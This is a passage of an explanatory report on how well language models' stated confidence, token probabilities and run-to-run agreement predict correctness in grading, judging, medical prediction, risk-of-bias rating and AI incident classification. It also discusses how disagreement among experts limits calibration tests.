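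Token probability had the highest ECE but separated right from wrong verdicts slightly better than stated confidence on two of the three datasets. Bentegeac and colleagues also found that token probabilities ranked medical answers well but overstated their accuracy. Some of the seven models reason before giving a verdict, which can push the probability of the verdict word towards 100%.

Stated confidence did better than the other methods, but a constant number would have done better still. On RiceChem, stated confidence had an average Brier score of 0.209 for the larger models (lower is better). Always stating 74% would have scored about 0.191 at the same accuracy. A constant would also have scored better on SciEntsBank (0.170 against 0.183) and Beetle (0.195 against 0.213). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the best calibrated of the seven, did better than a constant set to its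 own accuracy on two of the three datasets, but by 0.005 or less.

### Why a well-calibrated score can be of little use for sorting

Sorting means accepting some verdicts without a check and sending the rest to a person. When verdicts on RiceChem were sorted by the larger models' stated confidence, only 3.8% could skip the check. At that rate, about 8 of the supplier's 200 ratings from 40 schools could skip it, and staff would still have to check the other 192.

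Two hypothetical tools might each give 1,000 verdicts, 740 of them right. Either tool's confidence percentages could be calibrated even if they were all close to 74%. Sorting verdicts at a 10% risk limit, however, requires scores that identify a group in which at least 90% of the verdicts are right.

| Tool | Higher score | Lower score | ECE | Accepted at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on 500 verdicts, 400 right | 68% on 500 verdicts, 340 right | 0 | None |
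| B | 100% on 400 verdicts, 380 right | 90% on 600 verdicts, 360 right | 0.20 | 400 |

Tool A's percentages are perfectly accurate, so a reader who has only the printed percentages is better off with Tool A and can see that neither group of its verdicts is safe enough to accept. Tool B overstates its accuracy at both levels. Its verdicts are correct 95% of the time when it prints "100%" and 60% of the time when it prints "90%". Tool B is still better for a supplier that has checked enough cases to know this, because only 5% of its top-scored verdicts are wrong.

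In the grading study, for example, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest ECE of the larger models on SciEntsBank (0.081), but only about 20% of its verdicts could skip the check at the 10% limit, compared with an average of 31% for the larger models. At a 5% limit, its share was 11.5%. The highest share that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues observed at that limit was 19.5%, for Llama 3.3 70B on the same dataset, despite its higher ECE (0.117).

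Someone who accepts every verdict with a score above 0.8 will also accept most of the mistakes. The researchers advise setting cut-offs relative to the scores that a particular model gives. The ECE of GPT-OSS-120B changed by less than 0.01 between low, medium and high reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not solve the problem either.

These results are limited evidence about the school's tutor. All seven models are open, and the largest has 120 billion parameters, so a large commercial model might do better. Whether a student mentioned a chemical bond is also a more definite question than whether a privacy risk is medium or high. Finally, the models judged one rubric item at a time, but the researchers report calibration for whole datasets, so their results don't show whether the scores were well calibrated for some of RiceChem's 27 items and poorly calibrated for others. A school would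 want to know this about its five criteria.

### Judges that choose between two answers

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including commercial ones, as judges of 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Each pair contains one correct answer and one with a subtle error, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Radharapu and colleagues had also used JudgeBench to test their probes. Tian, Han and colleagues' prompt asked for the better answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order. They also ran each pair ten times and, for eight of the models, calculated token probabilities. The table shows six of the judges, with accuracy taken from the runs that asked for stated confidence.

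| Judge | Right choices | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | No result |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | No result |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

Most of the difference between these judges comes from their accuracy. If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, adding it to the accuracy gives the average stated confidence. By this estimate, 13 of the 14 models had an average confidence between 82 and 95%, while their accuracy ranged from 20 to 77%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B both averaged about 89% confidence, but Qwen was right far more often, so a reader could not have used that figure to tell which model was more accurate.

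As in the grading study, stated confidence usually had the lowest ECE. Agreement across ten runs of each pair had a higher ECE than stated confidence for 9 of the 14 models, and token probability had a higher ECE for 6 of the 8 models for which it was available. DeepSeek-R1 was a clear exception, as agreement across its runs was better calibrated than its stated confidence. Its majority choice over the ten runs was right 85.4% of the time.

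Four of the 14 judges were right at most 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random between two answers. The paper does not explain this. The scoring may have counted a choice as right only if the judge made it with the answers in both orders, or counted unreadable output as wrong. The first rule would exaggerate overconfidence, because a judge would have to be right twice while its stated confidence referred to one choice. Radharapu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.145 for the stated confidence of a Llama 70B judge on JudgeBench, compared with 0.474 for Llama 3.3 70B in this paper. Their judges also reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, whereas this paper's prompt put the explanation last. The ranking of the methods is therefore better supported than the size of the errors.

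The strongest judges did much better than the graders at sorting. Tian and colleagues looked at choices with a confidence within ten points of either end of the scale. For the two most accurate models, 69% and 63% of choices were in this range, and 91% and 88% of those were right. (Two of the paper's tables disagree on which figures belong to Qwen3-235B and which to DeepSeek-R1.) One of these judges could therefore have handled about two-thirds of the pairs at the grading study's 10% limit. For GPT-4o, only 21% of choices were in this range, and 71% of those were right.

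The researchers also had one model read the other models' choices, confidence scores and explanations before making its own choice. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose to 86.3% and ECE fell to 0.064, compared with 80% and 0.108 for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and ECE rose to 0.441. So having a second model review the first one's ratings helps only if the second model can judge the explanations well.

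### Asking for a choice or for a probability

Unlike grading and judging, the census study by Cruz and colleagues involves estimating how likely something is to happen. Its models date from 2024 and earlier, but it shows how the form of the question affects the answer. For the main question, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the researchers described 160,000 people by ten characteristics. They compared the multiple-choice form, which takes the risk score from the answer tokens, with a numeric form, in which the model writes the probability itself.

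Most commercial chat models are instruction-tuned, meaning they first learned to continue text and were then trained further to follow instructions. The table gives results for five such models. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate people above the income line from people below it.

| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, number | AUROC, multiple choice | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
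| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Asking for a number improved the calibration of every instruction-tuned model except Yi 34B, but slightly worsened discrimination. In the multiple-choice form, these models often gave scores near 0 or 1, even though the ten characteristics leave a person's income quite uncertain. Their untuned versions gave scores around 0.5. Instruction tuning did not improve Llama 3 70B's ranking, with an AUROC of 0.86 before and after, but the model's confidence went from 7 points too low to 22 points too high.

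The pattern makes sense if instruction tuning teaches a model to commit to the best answer. A model that estimates a 70% chance that someone earns more than $50,000 can pick "above $50,000" with near certainty, because that is the more likely option. The probability of the answer token then reflects the choice instead of the 70% estimate. A school that wants to know how likely a data breach is would therefore do better to ask the model for that probability directly than to rely on a high token probability for "yes".

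A model can be well calibrated on average and still make errors for particular groups. In the worst cases, Black people received scores 0.17 (Mixtral 8x22B) and 0.13 (Yi 34B) lower than Asian people with the same actual rate of high incomes. Calibration also varied between questions. Cruz and colleagues tested five questions, including employment and travel time to work, and found at least one well-calibrated model for each, but it was not the same model for all five. A supplier would have a similar problem if the best model for privacy was a poor one for security.

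### A probability and a confidence score for the same patient

The closest match to the school's output format comes from intensive care. Some patients who survive bleeding from a burst blood vessel in the brain later develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that can cause a stroke. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, compared how well GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive-care specialists predicted this condition. They used the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital and asked for three predictions per patient, the first using data up to day 1, the second up to day 3 and the third up to day 5.

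For each prediction, the model gave four things:

- a risk category (low, moderate or high)
- the probability of the complication, from 0 to 100
- its confidence in this risk estimate, from 0 to 100
- a rating for each of five domains, such as neurological severity and inflammation, showing whether the domain supported the prediction.

The probability carried useful information. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75, close to the specialists' 0.71 to 0.76. Its Brier score was 0.183 to 0.189, better than the 0.210 that would result from giving every patient the average risk of 30%.

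The confidence score was far less informative. It averaged about 74 for right predictions and 73 for wrong ones. Predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong less often than the others, but about a quarter of them were still wrong. By comparison, predicting that no patient would develop the complication would have been wrong for 30% of patients.

Part of this weakness may come from what the model was asked. It gave its confidence in a risk estimate, and one patient's outcome cannot prove such an estimate wrong. If the true risk is 40%, a model can be rightly confident in that figure whether or not the complication follows. The researchers compared confidence with whether predictions were right, but their main text does not explain how they decided whether a category or probability counted as right. Their result shows that readers could not use the score to spot wrong predictions,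 but it does not establish that the model misjudged the quality of its own estimates.

The confidence score was also less stable than the other outputs. For 20 patients, the researchers repeated every prediction twice in new chats. On a scale where 1 means all the variation comes from differences between cases rather than between runs, stability was 0.97 for the probability and only 0.53 for the confidence score. The confidence scores were so similar from case to case that even small changes between runs would lower their stability figure.

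The five domain ratings most closely resemble the school's five criteria, but they had no confidence scores of their own. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa between the model and the specialists ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 on the overall risk category and from −0.01 to 0.36 on the individual domains. A sound overall category therefore does not show that the domain ratings are sound. The low agreement on the domains does not prove that the model's ratings were wrong, because the specialists also agreed little with each other on them.

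Ay and colleagues point out that their results come from one hospital and from patients who were still under its care on day 5. Some of the data from days 3 and 5 were also collected after the complication had begun, which may have made prediction look easier than it is.

### Why the radiology study found almost no relation

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the grading study's recommendation to use stated confidence. The researchers generated 2,000 questions of the kind patients ask about their radiology reports, the written findings from medical scans. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered every question with and without details such as the patient's age, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the 12,000 answers from 1 (inaccurate or a clinically significant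 error) to 3 (accurate and comprehensive). The correlation between confidence and this score was at most 0.124, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

The two studies used different measures. A correlation measures whether confidence rises with quality, so it is closer to AUROC than to ECE. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, and 84% of its answers were accurate. Claude gave 71% of its answers a 9, and 94% of its answers were accurate. If a 9 means 90%, each model's most common score was within 6 points of its accuracy, a smaller gap than the average ECE of 0.166 in the grading study. The prompt did not define a 9 this way, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that what Shin and colleagues call a "calibration deficit" is mostly a lack of discrimination.

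The models also made few mistakes, which by itself lowers the correlation between confidence and correctness. An AUROC of 0.62 is typical of stated confidence in the grading study. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 when 75% of the answers are right, but only 0.09 when 95% are. Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.124 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60 for GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for the other two models. These figures are approximate, because real scores that cluster at 9 and 10 don't follow bell curves. But they suggest that confidence separates good answers from bad ones about equally well in the two studies.

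The reference scores also make the gap look wider. A panel of radiologists reviewed 1,200 of the answers. Gemini had given 121 of these a score below 3, and the panel accepted 99 of the 121 as accurate and comprehensive. The panel therefore rejected most of the errors Gemini had identified in this sample, even though it had read Gemini's reasons in disputed cases. If the other 10,800 answers are similar, even a confidence score that tracked the panel's judgement perfectly would correlate only weakly with Gemini's scores. The grading study, by contrast, compared each verdict with labels from established datasets.

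The study's most alarming figure also depends on which error count is used. The paper reports that 129 of the 146 most serious errors (88.4%) had a confidence of 8 or more. Its abstract and main table count only 131 such errors, which could raise the share to as much as 98%. The published rates imply that almost 99% of all answers had a confidence of 8 or more, so confidence was somewhat lower than usual on the serious errors if there were 146 of them, and hardly lower if there were 131. On either count, a patient would have learned almost nothing from seeing a score of 8, 9 or 10.

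The models answered questions about medical terms with 98% accuracy and questions about how certain a diagnosis was with 82% accuracy, but their average confidence was high for both. Similarly, in the school's record, "effect on vulnerable pupils" needs more interpretation than "security" if security means checking how pupils log in, and a model's confidence may not fall enough to reflect the difference.

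### The test that is missing

No published study appears to check a model's confidence on each criterion of a risk assessment against experts' ratings on the same criteria. Research on model-written assessments is scattered across security, medicine, education and finance, so such a study may exist in a field that others don't follow. Each known study lacks at least one part of this comparison.

*AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) compared a model's confidence scores for individual factors that a hospital might improve with experts' ratings of the same factors. The rank correlations were 0.38 and 0.36 on the two sets of results, so factors with higher confidence tended to get higher ratings. But the model gave its confidence that a factor was a gap the hospital could change, while the experts rated how far they agreed with the factor. The researchers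 describe their expected calibration error (ECE) as an exploratory comparison, not a test of probability calibration. The study shows that a model's confidence scores can partly follow expert opinion on individual factors, but not that a score of 85 means an 85% chance of matching the experts.

Two studies of risk include expert judgements but compare different numbers. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models and human experts rated scenarios based on the CIS Controls, a list of recommended security measures. The models' ratings rose and fell with the experts' but were lower overall, and few were above 3. A model that always rates one level too low can rank every scenario correctly and still get every level wrong, so a high correlation would not make up for such a shift. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* covers only five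 texts, and its plus-or-minus figures measure spread, not the chance of matching the experts.

The evidence tentatively suggests that the confidence scores from the school's model are more likely to be too high than too low, since overconfidence was the usual error in both grading and judging. If the head teacher has time to check only some of the ratings, starting with those that have the lowest confidence scores is probably slightly better than choosing at random. Agreement among repeated runs is likely to add little assurance that a rating is correct.

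The evidence does not establish how likely a judgement is to be correct at a given stated confidence. In the grading study, confidence scores were mostly above 0.8 and accuracy was about 74%, but this does not show that a judgement marked "85%" in the school's assessment has a 74% chance of being correct. Nor does it show that "Human oversight: medium risk, confidence 90%" is more likely to be right than "Effect on vulnerable pupils: medium risk, confidence 60%". The AUROC values from grading all pool many rubric items and may not hold within any one of them.

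Models also differ in whether they rate risks too low or too high. The models in the CIS Controls study rated risks lower than the experts did. GPT-5.5 Thinking tended to rate risks higher, putting patients in the low-risk category in 22% of its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists. The head teacher could not tell from a confidence score of 85% which of these mistakes to expect.

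Researchers could run the missing test with existing methods by comparing a model's ratings of real plans with experts' ratings, one criterion at a time. The main obstacle is the number of plans needed. Suppose 75% of the model's privacy ratings are right and the true AUROC is 0.62, as in the grading study. With 100 plans, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.06, so the result could easily be mistaken for guesswork. With 400 plans, it is about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish a weak signal from none. To rate 400 plans on five criteria, each expert on the panel would have to give 2,000 ratings.

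## When experts disagree about the right rating

To test whether confidence scores like the one in "Privacy: high risk, confidence 85%" are calibrated, a tester needs a reference rating for every plan in the test. But two data protection officers can read the same contract with equal care and choose different risk levels, because the documents omit details and the definitions of the levels are open to interpretation. The test result then depends on whose rating the tester treats as correct.

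### How a split among experts limits the score

Suppose 60% of data protection officers would rate the school's privacy risk "high" and 40% would rate it "medium". If the tester picks one officer at random as the reference, a model that answers "high" has a 60% chance of matching that officer's rating. No other answer has a better chance, however well the model reads the contract, so a confidence score of 95% would be 35 points too high.

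A score of 95% can be correct only if the reference is the majority view. "High" certainly matches the majority of the whole profession, and the missing 5% could reflect the model's doubt about which side is larger. In practice, testers ask only a handful of people. If three officers vote independently, "high" wins 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65). With eleven officers it wins 75% of the time, and it takes about 65 officers to reach 95%. Officers who discuss the plan can agree on one rating, but another panel might agree on a different one.

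The same limit applies to a whole test. If experts are unanimous on half of the plans and split 60 to 40 on the rest, the best possible model will give the most common rating every time and match a randomly chosen expert on 80% of plans. A tester who sees that score might wrongly conclude that the model misrated one plan in five.

In its prompt, the school asked for the probability that "a panel of data protection officers" would choose the same rating, but did not specify how many officers sit on the panel or whether they vote or discuss. If 60% of officers would choose that rating and 40% would not, the correct answer could be anything from 60% to almost 100%, depending on those details.

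### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is the share of cases in which they choose the same rating. This share can mislead, because two experts who rate nearly everything "low" will agree often even if neither can recognise a risky plan. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the experts agree, and p_e is the share expected if each expert kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the experts agree completely, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the following example, two pairs of experts each rate 100 plans and agree on 90 of them.

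| Pair | Both "low" | Both "high" | Different ratings | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert rates 50 plans "high" | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Each expert rates 5 plans "high" | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The experts in the second pair never agreed on a single high-risk plan, which the 90% conceals.

When the levels have an order, confusing "low" with "high" is worse than confusing "low" with "medium". Weighted kappa takes this into account:

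κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × share expected by chance)

The sums run over all pairs of ratings. In the quadratic version, w is the square of the distance between the two levels, so it is 1 for a gap of one level and 4 for a gap of two.

With few cases, one rating can change weighted kappa a great deal. Suppose two officers rate ten plans and agree on three "low", three "medium" and one "high". The second officer rates the other three plans "medium", while the first rates two of them "low" and one "high". Weighted kappa is 0.69. If the second officer had chosen "high" instead of "medium" for one of the plans that the first rated "low", weighted kappa would be 0.47, while plain kappa would stay at about 0.54.

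A large gap between agreement and kappa also occurs in real assessments. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had two experienced reviewers assess 128 studies of the health effects of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. The reviewers rated the risk that a flaw had distorted each study's results on eight criteria, such as selection bias and confounding. They gave the same rating in 81.2% of cases, but their weighted kappa was only 0.138.

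Kappa was low because the ratings were so lopsided. After discussion, the reviewers settled on "low" for 924 of 1,007 ratings and on "high" for none. Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance but is less affected by such a mix, was 0.964 for the same two reviewers. On the verbal scale that Adam and colleagues used, their agreement was "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC2. A tool that wrote "low" on every line would have matched 91.8% of the agreed ratings, slightly more than either reviewer did, but its kappa would have been zero.

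### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a public project, has compared language models with experts on ratings of harm from AI systems. It uses a language model to classify reports from the public AI Incident Database. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to its front page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the original software, which called Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms and classified the risk by subject and cause. In the second, it rated the severity of the harm in ten categories. Four cover financial losses and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other six cover injury or death, breaches of privacy, violations of human or civil rights, unequal treatment of different groups,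 abusive or malicious content, and the weakening of democratic norms.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The second call received only a structured list of harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong classifications. The tool also assigned each incident one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable, and stored a short justification for every decision.

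The early tool also produced one confidence rating for each incident. This rating followed the evidence reading, reflecting whether the reports held enough information for a reliable classification. Because it covered the whole incident, it could not show which severity rating was doubtful. If the reports documented a financial loss well but mentioned a privacy infringement only briefly, both severity ratings would carry the same confidence.

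Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Larger differences sometimes resulted from sparse or inconsistent reports. This is a reason to expect more errors where the tool had little information, but Mylius did not report whether incidents with low confidence ratings had more errors.

### The pilot of June 2026

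The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first comparison between models and experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for each rating. Eight models classified the same incidents, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time.

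Before their discussion, the reviewers had a weighted kappa of 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the EU AI Act risk level. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, one for each of ten kinds of harm in ten incidents, and the risk level figure on only ten. Many incidents probably involve only a few of these kinds of harm. If so, most severity ratings would be at the bottom of the scale, and kappa could be low for the same reason as in the PFAS reviews.

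Several models matched the agreed severity ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. On the EU AI Act level, however, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had a negative weighted kappa, so they agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Across all models and prompts, 57% of the errors on this question were too low and 43% too high, so the errors did not lean strongly enough in one direction for a simple shift to correct them.

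The MIT AI Risk Initiative then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' justifications and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately and all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications. But the team developed this prompt, and chose it from the six it tested, using the same ten incidents that it used for the final result, so the prompt may have scored best partly by luck. The initiative plans a larger study and intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking.

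The baseline also favors the models, because the pilot compared each model with the agreed labels but compared the reviewers with each other. Discussion removes many mistakes that only one reviewer made, so a model or reviewer tends to match the agreed labels more closely than two reviewers match each other. Adam and colleagues published both comparisons, along with the results for GPT-5-mini.

| Comparison in the PFAS study | Same rating | Weighted kappa |
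|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 with reviewer 2 | 81.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini with the agreed rating | 64.5% | 0.20 |
| Reviewer 1 with the agreed rating | 87.5% | 0.40 |
| Reviewer 2 with the agreed rating | 91.4% | 0.60 |

GPT-5-mini would have beaten the human baseline on weighted kappa by the pilot's standard, but it scored far below both reviewers when all three were compared with the same reference. Comparing the reviewers with the agreed rating favours them, because they wrote it. A third expert who took no part in the discussion would provide a fairer baseline.

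The pilot also illustrates why self-consistency cannot replace a comparison with experts. Each model classified every incident three times. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% over the five classifications, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly exceeded the human baseline on harm severity. Choosing a model by average consistency alone would have ruled it out, though it may have been more consistent on severity than its average suggests.

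The pilot did not test the confidence rating, and the tracker may no longer display one. An older description of the incident view in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists "information quality/confidence in analysis", and another version mentions "classification confidence". The current description lists classifications, severity and possible causes, but not confidence. It also claims that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and refers to a forthcoming article, but the front page still states that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The scale may have changed too, since the initiative's *incident timeline* refers to 13 categories of harm instead of ten.

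### Criterion by criterion in clinical trials

Medicine has far more expert ratings on separate criteria. Before researchers combine several clinical trials in a systematic review, they rate each trial's risk of bias. For randomised trials, many use a tool called RoB 2 to rate each of five domains as "low", "some concerns" or "high". Cochrane, which specialises in systematic reviews, includes these ratings in the reviews it publishes, so testers can compare a model's ratings with them.

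Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of 40 trials with two sets of reference ratings. One set came from the Cochrane reviews, and three trained reviewers produced the other by consensus. RoB 2 handles departures from the planned treatment differently depending on whether the review is about the effect of being assigned to a treatment or of adhering to it, so that domain has two rows.

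| Domain | Cochrane and reviewers agree | Model matches Cochrane | Model matches reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Departures from treatment (assignment) | 85% | 57.5% | 65% |
| Departures from treatment (adherence) | 95% | 50% | 55% |
| Missing data | 85% | 70% | 83.8% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Selective reporting | 77.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% |

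On selective reporting, the same ratings agreed with the reviewers 94% of the time and with Cochrane 74% of the time. A constant confidence of 94% would have been almost perfectly calibrated against the reviewers but 20 points too high against Cochrane.

The two groups of experts had followed different conventions. Some Cochrane authors gave experienced research teams the benefit of the doubt when a report left out details of the randomisation. In some trials, patients knew which treatment they had received and reported their own symptoms. Some Cochrane authors considered it enough that the staff who assessed the results did not know the treatment, but the three reviewers disagreed. The reviewers' ratings also suited the model better by design, because Huang and colleagues had refined the prompt on six other trials rated by the same reviewers and had told the reviewers to read only the main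 text of each report.

Disagreement among experts does not explain all of the model's errors. On adherence, the two references agreed on 95% of trials, but the model matched the reviewers on only 55%. Huang and colleagues also took the model's answers to the detailed questions within each domain and derived the rating with RoB 2's official rule. The match on adherence rose to 95%, so the model had apparently answered the questions well and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. (Since the reviewers rated 19 of these 20 trials "high", always writing "high" would also have scored 95%.)

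Studies from 2026 found similar variation between criteria. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 97 trials from a single Cochrane review. The share of GPT-5's answers that exactly matched the human answers ranged from 42% for measurement of the outcome, where weighted kappa was 0.29, to 71% for missing data. Merging the answer categories into two raised the match to between 80% and 98%, so many of the mismatches were differences of degree.

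Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5 check whether passages from the trial report supported each answer and its explanation. Only 60 to 65% passed, though some may have failed because the search missed the right passage. A confidence score could therefore correctly predict agreement with experts even when the model's reason has no basis in the document. If a head teacher reads "the contract sets no deletion date", a high score does not confirm that sentence.

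The hardest criterion varies with the material. In the PFAS study, GPT-5-mini did best on the assessment of outcomes (a 90.5% match) and worst on selection bias (28.1%). It received the passages the reviewers had used, so it did not have to find the evidence itself. It was more lenient than the agreed rating in 2.9% of cases and stricter in 32.6%, often because it treated missing information as a sign of bias, while the reviewers assumed that the study being assessed had followed normal practice.

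A subject expert then looked again at the 85 ratings on which GPT-5-mini and the reviewers fell on opposite sides of the scale, such as "low" and "probably high". After reading both justifications, the expert kept the reviewers' rating in 40 cases, sided with the model in 26 and chose something in between in 19. The expert knew which justification came from the model, which may have influenced the decisions. Still, the expert changed more than half of these reference ratings. In a calibration test against the reviewers' original ratings, the model's ratings in the 26 cases where the expert sided with it would have counted as mistakes, and high confidence in them as overconfidence.

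Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) found the lowest agreement in their preregistered study of four models, *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*. On 100 trials with published RoB 2 ratings, kappa between each model's rating of overall risk and the human rating was 0.06 to 0.13. They cite 0.15 to 0.20 as typical of trained human reviewers, so the models were not far below human agreement, which is itself very low. By contrast, GPT-5's weighted kappa for overall risk in Liang and colleagues' study was 0.81. Nyrhi's study used older models and unweighted kappa. Its reference ratings also came from several meta-analyses by different teams, whose combined habits are harder for a model to match than those of a single team, whereas Liang's study used one Cochrane review by one team, presumably with one set of conventions.

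### Fifty professionals and five models

Professionals' opinions can differ widely when they rate security risks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, 50 professionals read a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, and rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 10. Twenty-one worked in information security, and most of the others worked in general information technology. Five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each rated the same answers five times.

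The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' 3.60, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 18 controls. The supplier is fictional, so nobody can establish its real level of risk. When the researchers conclude that models systematically underestimate risk, "underestimate" can therefore only mean that the models rate it lower than these professionals do on average.

The professionals' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.44 points, which is larger than the 1.66-point gap between their average and the models' average. The published figures imply a typical distance (the root of the mean squared difference) of about 3.5 points between two randomly chosen professionals, and about 3.0 between one professional and the models' average. A tester who used a single professional as the reference would find the models closer to that person than a second professional would usually be.

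The result also depends on which professionals the models are compared with. The senior group's average rating was 3.87 and the less experienced group's was 3.12. ChatGPT 5 averaged 2.92, which was not significantly different from the less experienced group (p = 0.32), although the paper's text describes the difference as significant for every model. ChatGPT 5 also rated two of the 18 controls, vulnerability management and staff training, slightly higher than the professionals did on average. The evidence that models rate lower than professionals is strong for the other four models, but a supplier that compared ChatGPT 5 with less experienced staff might have found no bias.

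### Can one percentage describe a divided panel?

A critic could argue that disagreement this large makes a single percentage meaningless. If no rating is correct, the 85% cannot be the chance that the model's rating is correct. The number also combines the model's doubt about what the contract says with the experts' doubt about what counts as "high", and a reader cannot tell how much comes from each. On this view, the model should report that experts would disagree and leave the percentage out.

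*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for some questions. The framework estimates whether a type of harm from AI systems is growing faster than people's exposure to it, using a language model to search an incident database for relevant cases. In a check on two questions, the model's results fell within the variation among human assessors, though the researchers regard this as a sanity check because it involved so few data points. If public data cannot support an estimate, analysts ask experts for a plausible range. The analysts abstain if the experts reach no consensus or if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, and they treat the abstention as a valid finding.

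Abstaining makes sense when experts have almost no evidence to judge by. For the school, it would discard useful information, because a 60 to 40 split between "high" and "medium" still means that hardly anyone considers the risk low.

The opposing position is that the model should predict the spread of expert opinion. Instead of "high, 85%", it might output "high 60%, medium 35%, low 5%", meaning the share of data protection officers who would choose each level. Mengesha and colleagues use a similar format for questions on which they don't abstain. For chatbots' responses to users who talk about self-harm, they estimated that exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025, while harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7. Their software gave a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation was falling as exposure rose, 9.8% that both were rising, and 31.6% that no classification was possible.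 These figures express uncertainty about the estimates rather than disagreement among experts, but a forecast of expert ratings could take the same form.

The MIT pilot suggests a superficially similar method, which gives every category a relevance score instead of choosing one category. Relevance scores measure something different, though, because an incident can be fully relevant to both discrimination and malicious use. The scores therefore need not add up to 100%, and an expert's single rating cannot show whether they are right.

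A predicted spread can be tested with an extension of the Brier score:

penalty = Σ (p_k − y_k)²

Here p_k is the predicted share for level k, and y_k is 1 for the level that a randomly chosen expert picks and 0 for the others. If officers split 60 to 40 between "high" and "medium", a model that predicts this split has an average penalty of 0.48, while one that predicts 95 to 5 has an average penalty of 0.725. With many plans, the test needs only one randomly chosen officer per plan.

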